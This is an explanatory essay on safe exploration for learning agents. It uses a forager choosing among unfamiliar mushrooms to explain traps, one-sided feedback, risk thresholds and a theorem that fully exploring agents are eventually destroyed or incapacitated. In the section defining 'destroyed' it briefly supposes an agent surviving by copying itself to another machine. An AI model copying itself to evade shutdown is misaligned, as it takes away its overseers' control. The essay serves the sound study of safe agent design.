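# How a learning agent can avoid dangerous actions it has never tried

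## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Much learning works by trial and error, in which a learner tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. This method fails when an error is fatal, because the learner can't adjust afterward. Computer scientists study this problem under the name "safe exploration", and psychologists, statisticians and decision theorists have encountered versions of it too. They want to know what a learner would have to believe, and what rule it would have to use to choose actions, to avoid those that would destroy it while still trying enough of the others to live well.

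A forager arrives in a forest where 100 kinds of mushroom grow, all unfamiliar to her. Two kinds are lethal and the other 98 are good food. She does not know which kinds are lethal, and so far neither look nor smell gives her a clue. One meal of a lethal kind would kill her and end her learning. She also has a supply of familiar roots, dull but enough to live on, so on any day she can leave the mushrooms alone.

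### The terms

The forager is an agent: she repeatedly picks an action, observes what follows and collects a reward. Each day she can take one of 101 actions, which are eating one of the 100 kinds of mushroom or eating roots. The reward is a number that measures how well the day went. Here it is 1 for a meal of good mushrooms, one half for roots, and 0 for the day of a lethal meal and every day after it.

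A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define it as a function that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and gives a probability for each possible next action. "Eat roots for ever" and "try a new kind every Monday, and on other days eat whatever has done no harm" are both policies. Because the choice can depend on the whole history, one fixed policy can produce timid behaviour in the first month and confident behaviour in the tenth.

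A world-model is a complete account of what would follow from each action in each situation. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* defines it formally as something that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given everything up to and including the latest action. If the forager knows that exactly two of the 100 kinds are lethal, she has one world-model for each possible lethal pair, which makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 world-models.

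Her prior is the weight she gives each world-model before she has any evidence. With no reason to favour one pair over another, each gets 1/4,950. Any particular kind belongs to 99 of the pairs, so she gives it a 2% chance of being lethal. Her posterior is the set of weights she holds after seeing evidence, and Bayes' rule takes her from one to the other:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a world-model and e is the evidence. Suppose she eats kind 1 and wakes up well. That outcome had probability zero in the 99 world-models where kind 1 is lethal, so she rules them out. The probability of each of the other 4,851 rises from 1/4,950 to 1/4,851. Kind 1 is now certainly food, but the probability that any given untried kind is lethal has risen slightly, from 2/100 to 2/99.

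A forager who did not know how many of the 100 kinds were lethal would need a world-model for each of the 2^100 ways of sorting them into lethal and harmless. Her prior would also have to include a guess about how dangerous forests tend to be. Animals may have such guesses. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* models mice approaching a strange object as agents with a prior over how hazardous the object is, and uses that prior to explain part of each mouse's caution.

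Everything so far assumes that the true world is on the agent's list with more than zero weight, an assumption called realizability. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it as common in Bayesian work and warns that without it an agent's probabilities can become badly wrong. In the forest, suppose that three kinds are lethal but the forager allows only for pairs. If she sees two kinds kill other animals and takes that as proof, she puts all her weight on that pair and becomes certain that the third lethal kind is food.

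Exploration means taking an action partly or wholly for what it will reveal. An agent explores when it tastes any mushroom for the first time, but it learns nothing from eating familiar roots.

A trap is a state that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve afterwards, or an action that leads to such a state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which an agent earns 1 on every turn as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it enters a state where every action earns 0 forever. Formally, V(s) is the best long-run average reward that the agent can still reach from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the best it can still reach after taking action a there. An action is a trap when Q(s, a) is lower than V(s). On the forager's first morning, V is 1 because there is good food for every day of her life if she can find it. Eating a lethal meal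 is a trap because the best she can reach afterwards is 0. Eating roots for dinner loses her half a point that day but leaves the forest unchanged, so Q is still 1 and the meal is not a trap.

Lost reward alone does not identify the traps. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with some stated better policy, here eating good mushrooms every day. Over 10,000 days, a forager who dies on day 10 has a regret of about 9,990, and one who eats only roots has a regret of 5,000. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of days, but the root-eater can change her diet on any day. Regret also depends on when the comparison starts. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent in a trap is behaving optimally from that point on, because the best possible policy would now do just as badly. The loss shows up only when regret is measured from before the fatal meal.

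A reader commenting on *Musings on Exploration*, an essay on decision theory, pointed out that whether an action counts as a trap depends on how we describe our uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while action B gives even odds. If we think of this as one world with random outcomes, A is simply the better choice. But we could also be uncertain about which of several worlds we are in, each with its outcome already settled, and then A is a trap in the worlds where it is certain to lead to hell. The forager could likewise treat the first bite of any kind as simply a 2% gamble. The division into pairs suits her better, because whether kind 40 is lethal is a fixed fact about that kind, which she might learn without eating it.

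### Two errors and the evidence they leave

An option is dangerous or harmless, and the agent takes it or refuses it. That makes four outcomes.

| | The agent takes it | The agent refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Missed danger (false negative). The agent learns the truth and can no longer use it. | Correct refusal. The agent learns nothing. |
| **Harmless** | Correct acceptance. The agent learns that the option is harmless. | Needless avoidance (false positive). The agent learns nothing. |

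"Positive" here means "judged dangerous", as in a medical test. False positives and false negatives are seldom equally bad, and Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) argue that when they aren't, a biased judge can do better than an unbiased one.

The problem arises in the right-hand column. Suppose the forager decides never to eat kind 40. This saves her life if kind 40 is lethal, but loses her a good dinner if it is food. She observes the same things every day in either case, so her posterior on kind 40 never changes.

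In ordinary life, this biases a learner who repeats what went well against options that at first looked worse than they are. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) explains that people return to options they overrate, and further experience corrects them, but they avoid options they underrate, so those errors remain.

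A learner can keep underestimating an option even without avoiding it completely. Denrell imagines a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Suppose the option's true average is zero. If the first two samples average +1, the expected average after ten more is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the expected average after one more is −2/3. The unlucky learner keeps four times as much of the initial error, though both learners took plain averages and neither reasoned badly.

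Under the hot stove effect, a learner can at least correct optimistic errors through experience, but a forager who wrongly judges a lethal mushroom safe finds out too late. Her pessimistic errors also go uncorrected, because she never gets the evidence that would show an avoided mushroom is safe. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives the same reason for why such errors persist.

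Computer scientists model this one-sided feedback as apple tasting. A learner meets a series of apples, some of them rotten, and must taste or discard each one. Discarding a good apple and tasting a rotten one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good. The model goes back to *Apple tasting* by Helmbold and co-authors (2000). Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) list some applications in *Apple Tasting*. Users often do not check the mail that a spam filter discards, so the filter gets no feedback on its mistakes there. When a court keeps someone in prison on a prediction that they will reoffend, nobody finds out whether they would have.

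The closest version to the forager's position is the one that Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study, where the learner chooses which apple to consider next, as a shopper does at a market stall. Two differences remain. In their game every mistake costs the same single point, and a rotten apple is only an unpleasant mouthful, after which the tasting goes on. (Readers who turn to this literature should know that it counts "taste" as the positive answer, so the names of the errors swap: eating the rotten apple is the false positive.)

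### The aim

The agent should never take a dangerous action and, subject to that, should avoid as few harmless ones as possible. For the forager, let E be the set of kinds she ever eats. E must contain neither of the two lethal kinds, and it should contain as many of the 98 harmless kinds as possible. Her needless avoidance is the number of harmless kinds left out of E, from 0 to 98.

The words "over its whole life" make the requirement hard to meet, because small risks add up. If a forager's rule for choosing food lets through one fatal meal in a thousand, the forager has about a 63% chance of dying within a thousand meals. Some researchers accept a small total risk instead of requiring none. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter practising a stunt it learned by watching an expert. The helicopter has to vary the manoeuvre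 to improve. Although repairs are expensive, Moldovan and Abbeel accept a low probability of a crash because they think it impossible to rule out every accident.

They also state the aim in a useful mathematical form. Whereas most earlier methods maximized a single quantity, theirs maximizes what the agent gains from exploring while considering only policies whose expected safety score reaches a set minimum. The safety score measures different things for different jobs. A robot crawling through an earthquake site should always be able to get back to where it started, so it must not wedge itself in rubble. A chemical plant trying out new settings should keep revenue high enough to cover expenses. The helicopter should stay within ranges of speed, height and tilt that experienced pilots have marked as safe. The robot is the closest to the forager, because it must avoid a trap in the sense defined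 above.

The forager can meet the first half of the aim by eating only roots forever. E is then empty, and she avoids every lethal kind, but she also needlessly avoids all 98 good kinds. If she knows only the number of lethal kinds, she cannot do better without some risk, because every untried kind has at least a 2% chance of killing her. To do better, she needs evidence from a source other than a fatal bite.

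Even this dull solution depends on the roots. Without them, refusing every mushroom is itself a trap, because the agent starves. Many real agents are sometimes in that position. A helicopter in mid-air has no neutral action, so the pilots' ranges in Moldovan and Abbeel's example are those from which it would land safely if the controls shut down. Outside those ranges, an agent that declines every risky action may still crash.

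### Where the question arose

The phrase "safe exploration" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from reward. Much of the field's theory concerns ergodic worlds, where the agent can get from any state to any other if it acts suitably. In such a world, Cohen and colleagues write, "there is no such thing as real danger". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts an agent playing Atari games, which returns to the start whenever it loses, with a robot that drives off a cliff and learns nothing from it. According to Kosoy, most methods with proven guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or allow many fatal mistakes during training. Neither kind of method is suitable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot if no simulation is realistic enough to train it in.

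The same gap appears in theories of idealized agents with unlimited computing power. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s, is an agent that gives some weight to every world-model a computer could run, favoring simpler ones, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could implement it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it does not take. Similarly, a forager who could calculate without limit and considered every possible forest could still be wrong about kind 40 all her life.

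Decision theorists came to the problem by studying agents that are certain about their own future actions. A common way to work out what an action A would lead to is to compute the probability of an outcome B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Demski and Garrabrant ask what happens when an agent is certain that it will not take A. Both numbers are then zero, and 0/0 is undefined. A forager who is sure she will never touch kind 40 therefore cannot use this method to work out what touching it would do to her.

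If the agent has a little doubt about which action it will take, the division is possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects the right-hand path to end badly because it would be malfunctioning in every case where it went right, so it keeps left. A forager who would eat kind 40 only in a delirious fever could likewise judge the mushroom dangerous just because of the fever.

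One remedy is to force the agent to take every action with some small probability, so that its predictions rest on experience. *Musings on Exploration* objects that the available actions may include launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting the agent's own source code with random bits. It proposes that an agent explore only when it believes the action will not lead into a trap and expects the knowledge gained to outweigh what it gives up by exploring. Such an agent needs trustworthy beliefs about actions it has never taken.

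## Deciding how many missed dangers to accept

A forager who accepts no risk eats only roots. If she accepts some risk, she has to decide how much. The simplest method is to weigh what she could gain from an option against what she could lose.

### The expected-value threshold

Suppose an option gains the agent G if it is harmless and costs it L if it is dangerous, while refusing it changes nothing. If the agent gives the option a probability p of being dangerous, the expected value of taking it is

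(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive only when p is below G/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 999, the agent should take the option only if p is below 0.001. An agent following this rule often refuses options that are probably fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank can reasonably decline even though it is most likely legitimate.

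Suppose one more edible kind would add G to the forager's life, and death would take away 999 times as much. Each kind has a 2% chance of being lethal, which is 20 times the threshold of 0.1%, so she refuses all 100. She misses no dangers but needlessly avoids 98 good foods, the same result as if she had refused all risk from the start.

Evidence could change this. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a kind is lethal divided by the probability that it is edible. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

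odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | lethal) / P(evidence | edible)

Her odds that the kind is lethal start at 2/98, or 1/49, and must fall below 1/999. So she needs evidence that is more than about 20.4 times as likely if the kind is edible as if it is lethal (999/49 ≈ 20.4). If 90% of edible kinds show some sign, such as slugs feeding on them, that sign is enough only if fewer than about 4.4% of lethal kinds also show it.

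Doctors can often also run a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. A test would not change what the forager eats if no result could move her probability across 0.001.

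The forager has to set L at 999 herself, based on a further judgement that death is far worse than a dull diet. The daily rewards in the original example would not produce that figure. A good mushroom there earned her half a point more than roots, and death lost her half a point a day compared with living on roots. Eating one edible kind every day would therefore gain her as much as death would lose her, so the threshold would be one half and she would take the 2% gamble on her first morning.

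The forager also has to measure gains and losses from the same starting point. Elkan criticizes a cost table published with German loan data, which lists a cost of 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, although the bank ends up with the same money either way. He recommends measuring every outcome from the agent's position before it decides. If the forager counted a good dinner as a gain of 1 when she ate it and a loss of 1 when she refused it, she would double G by accident.

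### Why a calibrated agent still misses dangers

A calibrated agent that takes 1,000 independent options, each with a 0.001 probability of danger, has a 63% chance of meeting at least one danger (1 − 0.999^1,000), the same as the forager with her thousand risky meals. Better calibration cannot lower this chance, because an agent that assigns many options a probability of 0.001 is calibrated only if about one in a thousand of them turns out to be dangerous.

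A forager can also be perfectly calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If two of the 100 kinds are lethal and she gives every kind a 2% chance of being lethal, her probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but she cannot tell one kind from another. An agent can also rank dangers correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Elkan describes this fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, simple programs that treat each clue as independent of the others. They tend to rank cases in the right order but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. An agent with this fault could rank the two lethal kinds as the most suspicious in the forest and still give each a probability of 0.0005, so it would accept both as safe. Elkan suggests keeping the ranking and finding a better cut-off by experiment, but to do this the forager would need mushrooms whose effects she already knew.

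Moving to a new place can also spoil good calibration. Suppose the forager learned to judge mushrooms in a valley where one kind in 1,000 was lethal, and a certain smell there indicated a 0.05% chance that a kind was lethal. In the new forest, the prior odds that a kind is lethal are about 20.4 times higher, so the same smell indicates a chance of about 1%, ten times her threshold. Elkan proves a general formula for this correction, which holds if only the base rate has changed.

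To miss almost no dangers, an agent needs an upper bound on the danger of each option. A bound that is too low may kill the agent, which is worse than rejecting a good option because its bound is too high. The bounds have to hold for all the options at once, because the agent chooses among them. Suppose it has 10,000 options and each bound has a 1% chance of being too low. On average, 100 bounds will be too low, and an agent looking for the safest options will tend to pick the ones with those bounds.

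The agent can guard against this with the union bound. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent. If each of the 10,000 bounds has a one-in-a-million chance of being too low, the chance that any of them is too low is at most 1%.

### A budget for a whole lifetime

The same sum converts a limit on lifetime risk into a limit for each choice. If the agent accepts a 1% total risk over 10,000 choices, it can allow a risk of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, for each. At a risk of 0.001 per choice, it would almost certainly meet a danger before the end. The stricter limit requires much stronger evidence. Starting from odds of 1/49 that a kind is lethal, the forager would now need evidence about 20,400 times more likely if the kind is edible than if it is lethal.

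She can do better by counting only the choices that carry a new risk. Once she has eaten a kind safely, eating it again adds no risk. She will take at most 100 first bites, so she can accept a risk of one in 10,000 for each, and evidence about 204 times likelier for an edible kind than for a dangerous one is enough. She could also divide her total allowed risk among only the few kinds she most wants to eat.

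An agent with no fixed lifespan can't divide its budget equally among its risky choices, because each share would be zero. It could use half the budget on its first risky choice, a quarter on the next and so on, and the total would never exceed 1%. But by the twentieth choice it could allow a risk of only about one in 100 million. Any agent that keeps to a finite budget must eventually find much safer options or stop taking new risks.

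As L grows, the threshold G/(G + L) falls towards zero. It falls fastest at first, from 1/2 when L equals G to 1/11 when L is ten times G and 1/101 when L is a hundred times G. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, show that even an arbitrarily weak belief in danger justifies caution if missing a danger is sufficiently worse than a false alarm.

In the limit, the agent refuses every option that has any chance at all of being dangerous. If it gives some weight to a world-model in which each untried option is fatal, it never tries anything. Matters change if refusing is dangerous too. Let r be the probability that refusing kills the agent. Taking the option is then better when

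(1 − p) × G > (p − r) × L

As L grows without limit, this holds only if p is no higher than r. The agent then picks the action least likely to kill it and uses the gain G only to break ties. A forager with no roots would have to eat the mushroom she thought least likely to be lethal, however bad it tasted.

### The smoke detector principle

Animals face the same choice when they hear a noise in the bushes. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, supposes that a panicked flight uses 300 kilocalories and that an animal loses 300,000 if it stays put and is attacked. If fleeing always protects the animal, it should flee whenever the probability of a predator is above 0.001. This is the forager's threshold again. Staying put saves 300 kilocalories if the noise is harmless and loses a net 299,700 if it is not, which is 999 times as much.

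Nesse calculates that fleeing at this threshold will be a false alarm 999 times out of 1,000, and argues that a good system normally produces such false alarms. He calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with many false alarms from a device that may one day save their lives. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the idea to medicine. Pain, fever, cough and anxiety often do nothing useful in a given case, so a doctor can often suppress them safely, but suppressing a cough after surgery occasionally leads to pneumonia.

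The figure of 999 in 1,000 applies only to noises exactly at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from predators, and the animal flees from those too. To find the share of false alarms among all flights, Nesse uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to decide between two possibilities on the basis of an unreliable cue. Harmless noises cluster around one average loudness and dangerous noises around a higher one, but the two groups overlap. The animal flees from anything louder than some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off means fewer missed predators and more false alarms. In the terms used for the forager, the best cut-off is the loudness x at which

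P(x | dangerous) / P(x | harmless) = [P(harmless) / P(dangerous)] × [G / L]

Nesse first sets the two averages two standard deviations apart and makes a missed predator 1,000 times as bad as a flight. If half of all noises come from predators, the animal should flee from nearly every noise. It then misses about four predators in a million and flees from 99.3% of harmless noises, so half of its flights are false alarms. If only a tenth of noises come from predators, it misses about 400 predators in a million, and 89% of its flights are false alarms.

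Sharper hearing reduces false alarms. With the averages four standard deviations apart, false alarms make up 65% of flights, and the share of harmless noises that cause a flight falls from 91% to about 21%. (Nesse writes that this share stays the same, but his figure of 65% requires it to fall.) The animal also misses slightly more predators, 0.07% instead of 0.04%. Because it is minimizing its total losses, it accepts these extra misses in exchange for many fewer wasted flights.

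These results show that an alarm can give many false warnings and still be worth having. They don't show that any real animal's alarm is well set, and Nesse says he could find no measurements of how the cues are distributed in nature. He also gives an example of caution that may be excessive. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000. Nesse suspects that a town might be safer if it put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

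Psychologists have extended the same reasoning to a stronger claim, that natural selection favours distorted beliefs when one error does more harm than the other. McKay and Efferson object that an animal can believe, correctly, that a noise is probably harmless and still run. Ordinary expected-value reasoning explains how its behaviour can be lopsided while its beliefs are accurate. They allow that distorted beliefs could help a creature whose brain cannot form accurate ones. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment in which making one error worse than the other led people to make it less often and the other error more often. A prompt designed to make them see hidden agents behind events had no detectable effect on their choices. This is a reason for the forager to express her caution only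 through her threshold, because if she also exaggerated the danger of each mushroom, she would count the harm of death twice.

Another objection is that signal detection theory can give the wrong answer when decisions are repeated. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modelled an animal that uses one unit of energy at each step and gains two whenever it feeds. It dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present, and it can breed once it has stored ten units. As predators become more common, the animal does best to ignore more of the warning signs, whereas signal detection theory implies that it should flee more readily. If it flees, it will have to feed later, when it is hungrier and the danger is just as great.

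Trimmer and colleagues apply this to food. Where poisonous foods are rare and other food is plentiful, a forager should avoid anything slightly suspicious, but where poisonous foods are common, she may have to try doubtful ones. This reversal of the standard result depends on the danger lasting and on the forager using up her reserves when she refuses food. A forager with a steady supply of roots loses no strength by waiting, so the standard result holds for her, and she should be more cautious when more foods are poisonous.

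The signal-detection calculation also assumes that the animal already knows what dangerous and harmless things sound like. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) models a fox that has to learn from experience. Each burrow it finds contains either a rabbit, worth 1, or a badger, worth −1. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good country and three quarters in bad country, and the fox starts out thinking that good and bad country are equally likely. Meacham and Bergstrom calculated what foxes following the best policy for deciding when to dig would believe after 20 burrows. In bad country, only 0.2% wrongly thought the country was good. In good country, 11.1% wrongly thought it was bad, mostly because they had met badgers early and stopped digging.

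This is the hot stove effect in animals that learn as well as possible. When the foxes can also listen at the burrow but have to learn what the sounds mean, the gap narrows to 8.8% against 4.5%. Some false alarms may therefore come from an individual's bad luck, even though its policy is the best on average. The badgers in this model only injure the fox, and digging to find out would be much harder to justify if they killed it.

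### Capping one error

The forager may be unable to say how many lost dinners would be as bad as her death. The Neyman-Pearson approach lets her set a limit on missed dangers instead. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes it as picking the rule with the fewest false alarms among those that miss at most a chosen fraction α of the dangerous cases. Moldovan and Abbeel's method for robots that explore has a similar form.

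Suppose the forager discovers that rubbing a strip of bark on a mushroom darkens the bark, and that lethal kinds usually darken it more. The readings for lethal and safe kinds overlap in the same way as Nesse's noises. She tests all 100 kinds and eats every kind whose reading falls below her cut-off. The table compares the cut-off that minimizes expected cost, with L = 999 and G = 1, to the cut-off that caps her total risk of eating a lethal kind at 1%.

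| | Averages 2 standard deviations apart | Averages 4 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowest expected cost** | Eats about 30 of the 98 edible kinds, with a 1.2% risk of eating a lethal one | Eats about 88, with a 0.6% risk |
| **Risk capped at 1%** | Eats about 28, with a 1% risk | Eats about 90, with a 1% risk |

A more accurate test helps her under either approach. If she minimizes her overall loss, her risk depends on how accurate the test is, and with the weaker test it rises above 1%. If she caps her risk at 1%, it stays there, and the only benefit of a better test is that she can eat more kinds.

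Both approaches use a cut-off on the same ratio of probabilities, so every cap implies some value of L. The 1% cap amounts to valuing her life at about 1,140 times a new food with the weaker test, and about 490 times with the sharper one. Defenders of expected cost can fairly ask why a better test should make her life worth less. But she can only avoid this by choosing a value for L, and she may find a small error in that value harder to notice than a 1% risk of death.

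The cap α also applies to each dangerous option separately, so her total risk depends on how many there are. If she has a 0.5% chance of accepting each lethal kind, her total risk is about 1% in a forest with two lethal kinds and about 22% in one with fifty. To turn α into a limit on her lifetime risk, she needs some idea of how many dangers she will face.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods, warns that a rule tuned to meet the cap exactly on a sample can easily exceed it on new cases. One remedy is to rank known examples of the dangerous class by how suspicious they look and choose a cut-off strict enough that the true error rate stays below α with high probability. A spam filter can use thousands of old messages for this, but the forager has just arrived in the forest and has no collection of mushrooms she already knows to be lethal.

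## Why trying everything is not an option

Suppose the forager has no test for mushrooms and simply tastes one new kind after another. The chance that she avoids both lethal kinds in her first k tastings is

(100 − k) × (99 − k) / 9,900

Her probability of surviving is about 0.81 if she tries 10 kinds of food and about 0.25 if she tries 50. She cannot survive trying all 100. On average, she finds about 33 good foods before she eats one that kills her.

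The forager could explore more slowly. Many learning programs use ε-greedy exploration, in which they usually do what seems best but act at random with a small probability ε. If she tries a new kind of food on one random day in a hundred, she lives longer, to about day 3,400 on average, but the fatal meal still comes at about the 34th tasting. She could also explore less and less often. If her chance of tasting something new on day t is 1/t, the chances add up to infinity, so in an unlimited life she eventually tries every kind. If the chance is 1/t², she can expect fewer than two tastings in her life, and she leaves nearly all the good food untried.

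### Two worlds that look the same

No cleverer schedule solves the problem in general. Imagine an agent with one button it has never pressed. Depending on which of two possible worlds the agent is in, the button leads either to heaven, a reward of 1 every day forever, or to hell, a reward of 0 every day forever. In both worlds the agent earns a reward of 0.5 a day if it leaves the button alone, and it can find out which world it is in only by pressing the button.

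Until the agent presses the button, it sees the same things in both worlds, so any policy has the same probability q of ever pressing it in either one. In the heaven world the agent loses at least (1 − q)/2 a day on average by not pressing, and in the hell world it eventually loses q/2 a day on average by pressing. These losses add up to at least one half, so in at least one world the agent loses a quarter of a point a day or more. More computing power would not help, because before pressing the agent has no evidence about which world it is in.

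Hutter gives a harsher version, called HeavenHell, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The agent's first action, 0 or 1, determines all its reward, and the right choice depends on which of two worlds it is in. Over m steps, an agent that knows its world earns a total reward of m. An agent that doesn't know earns nothing in one of the two worlds, whichever action it picks. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it earns m/2 on average in each world, half of what the informed agent earns.

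Hutter thought it unfair to hold a lifetime of lost reward against an agent for one choice it had no information about. He suggested counting each wrong decision as at most one error, judged from the situation the agent is actually in. He called an agent asymptotically optimal if its share of wrong decisions shrinks towards zero over time. An agent that goes to hell on its first move meets this standard, because that move counts as only one error.

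### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter made the idea precise in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in a given world, written V, is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on, so V also lies between 0 and 1. V* is the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world of some chosen class,

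V* − V → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines, one that pays out two-thirds of the time and one that pays out one-third of the time. The strong version requires his probability of choosing the better machine to approach 1, while the weak version lets him keep making mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of his choices that are mistakes goes to zero.

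Even an agent stuck in a trap it cannot escape meets this demand, so the demand may look very modest. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* acknowledges this and calls it apparently unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with irreversible mistakes. But an agent that has not yet fallen into a trap has to explore to meet the demand. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of asymptotically optimal agents, warns that in uncertain worlds with traps they must explore so boldly that they eventually fall in.

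### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They require the agent to be asymptotically optimal in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Their No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value in the true world never approaches 1, so it cannot earn near-perfect rewards forever. Perfect days can still occur, even infinitely often. The forest as first described violates No Heaven, because good mushrooms earn 1 every day. Suppose instead that rain spoils one dinner in ten, so that even the best diet averages 0.9.

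The theorem is that if the true world satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any event you care to name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The main step is to show that the agent tries everything, over and over:

1. Pick any experiment, such as eating kind 40, and any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, such as a morning when kind 40 is growing beside the path. Suppose the agent does the experiment in that situation only seven times and then never again.
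2. Construct a decoy world that matches the true world until the agent does the experiment for the eighth time. From then on, every reward is 1. If a computer can calculate the true world's probabilities, it can calculate the decoy's too, so the agent has to do well in the decoy.
3. Because the agent never does the experiment an eighth time, it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way.
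4. In the decoy, the agent could raise its value to 1 each time the situation recurs. Its actual value stays below 1 by some margin, because by assumption it does so in the true world. The gap between V* and V therefore never closes, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the decoy. This is a contradiction, so the agent must do the experiment infinitely often.

The same argument applies to experiments that take several steps. If an agent started such an experiment infinitely often but finished it only seven times, then in some decoy world it would keep stopping one step short of heaven.

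An event is accessible if some fixed plan, started from some recognizable situation that keeps recurring, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε each time. The agent will carry out that plan infinitely often. After N separate attempts, the probability that the event still has not happened is at most (1 − ε)^N, which falls towards zero as N grows. If ε is 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

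Nobody believes that an eighth helping of kind 40 leads to heaven, and the agent does not have to believe it to try it, because its guarantee covers every computable world, however unlikely. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never thought it likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

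### What "destroyed" and "incapacitated" mean

The title of the paper comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that nothing the agent does affects what it observes and receives. Either definition could give the wrong answer. For example, if an agent had copied itself to another machine before the original stopped receiving rewards, some people would say that it had survived. For anyone who insists on a formal definition, Cohen and colleagues suggest counting an agent as destroyed if a particular person, shown its history, would say so with probability above 90%.

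An agent is called incapacitated if, from some point on, it no longer has a recurring and recognizable opportunity to destroy itself with at least some fixed probability, however small. A chess program never had such an opportunity, and it plays no worse for lacking one. But if a person or an autopilot lost every means of self-destruction, they would also lose most of what they can do.

"Incapacitated" is a harsh word for some of the cases it covers. A forager tied up in a cave would count, but so would one who had somehow made the whole forest safe, and the theorem covers both without distinguishing them. But it applies equally to "the forager loses a hand" and "the forest burns down", so to escape all such events she would have to make each one impossible before she tried it.

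The theorem also describes an unlimited future with no deadline, so an agent that runs for ten years might come to no harm. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being accessible in situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time, although rarer opportunities for it may remain.

Researchers have designed several theoretical agents that satisfy one of the two definitions. A Thompson sampling agent samples a world-model from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this agent's value approaches the best possible on average. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time. A third agent, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects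 to learn, and is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts future rewards in the usual way. According to Cohen and colleagues, all three try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The risk an agent takes by exploring depends heavily on the range of worlds it has to consider. If the forager considers only the 4,950 possible pairs of lethal kinds and uses Thompson sampling, she takes a single 2% risk on her first mushroom and, if she survives, can eat that kind for the rest of her life. She has no reason to taste others because none of her world-models contains anything better. The theorem, however, applies to an agent that cannot rule out any computable world in advance.

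### Assuming that no mistake is final

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming an ergodic world, where the agent can always get back to any state. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies traps as the central difficulty for agents that learn by acting, and gives ergodic worlds as a well-studied class without traps. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that one reason for the assumption is that, without it, an agent could jump into a trap and count as optimal.

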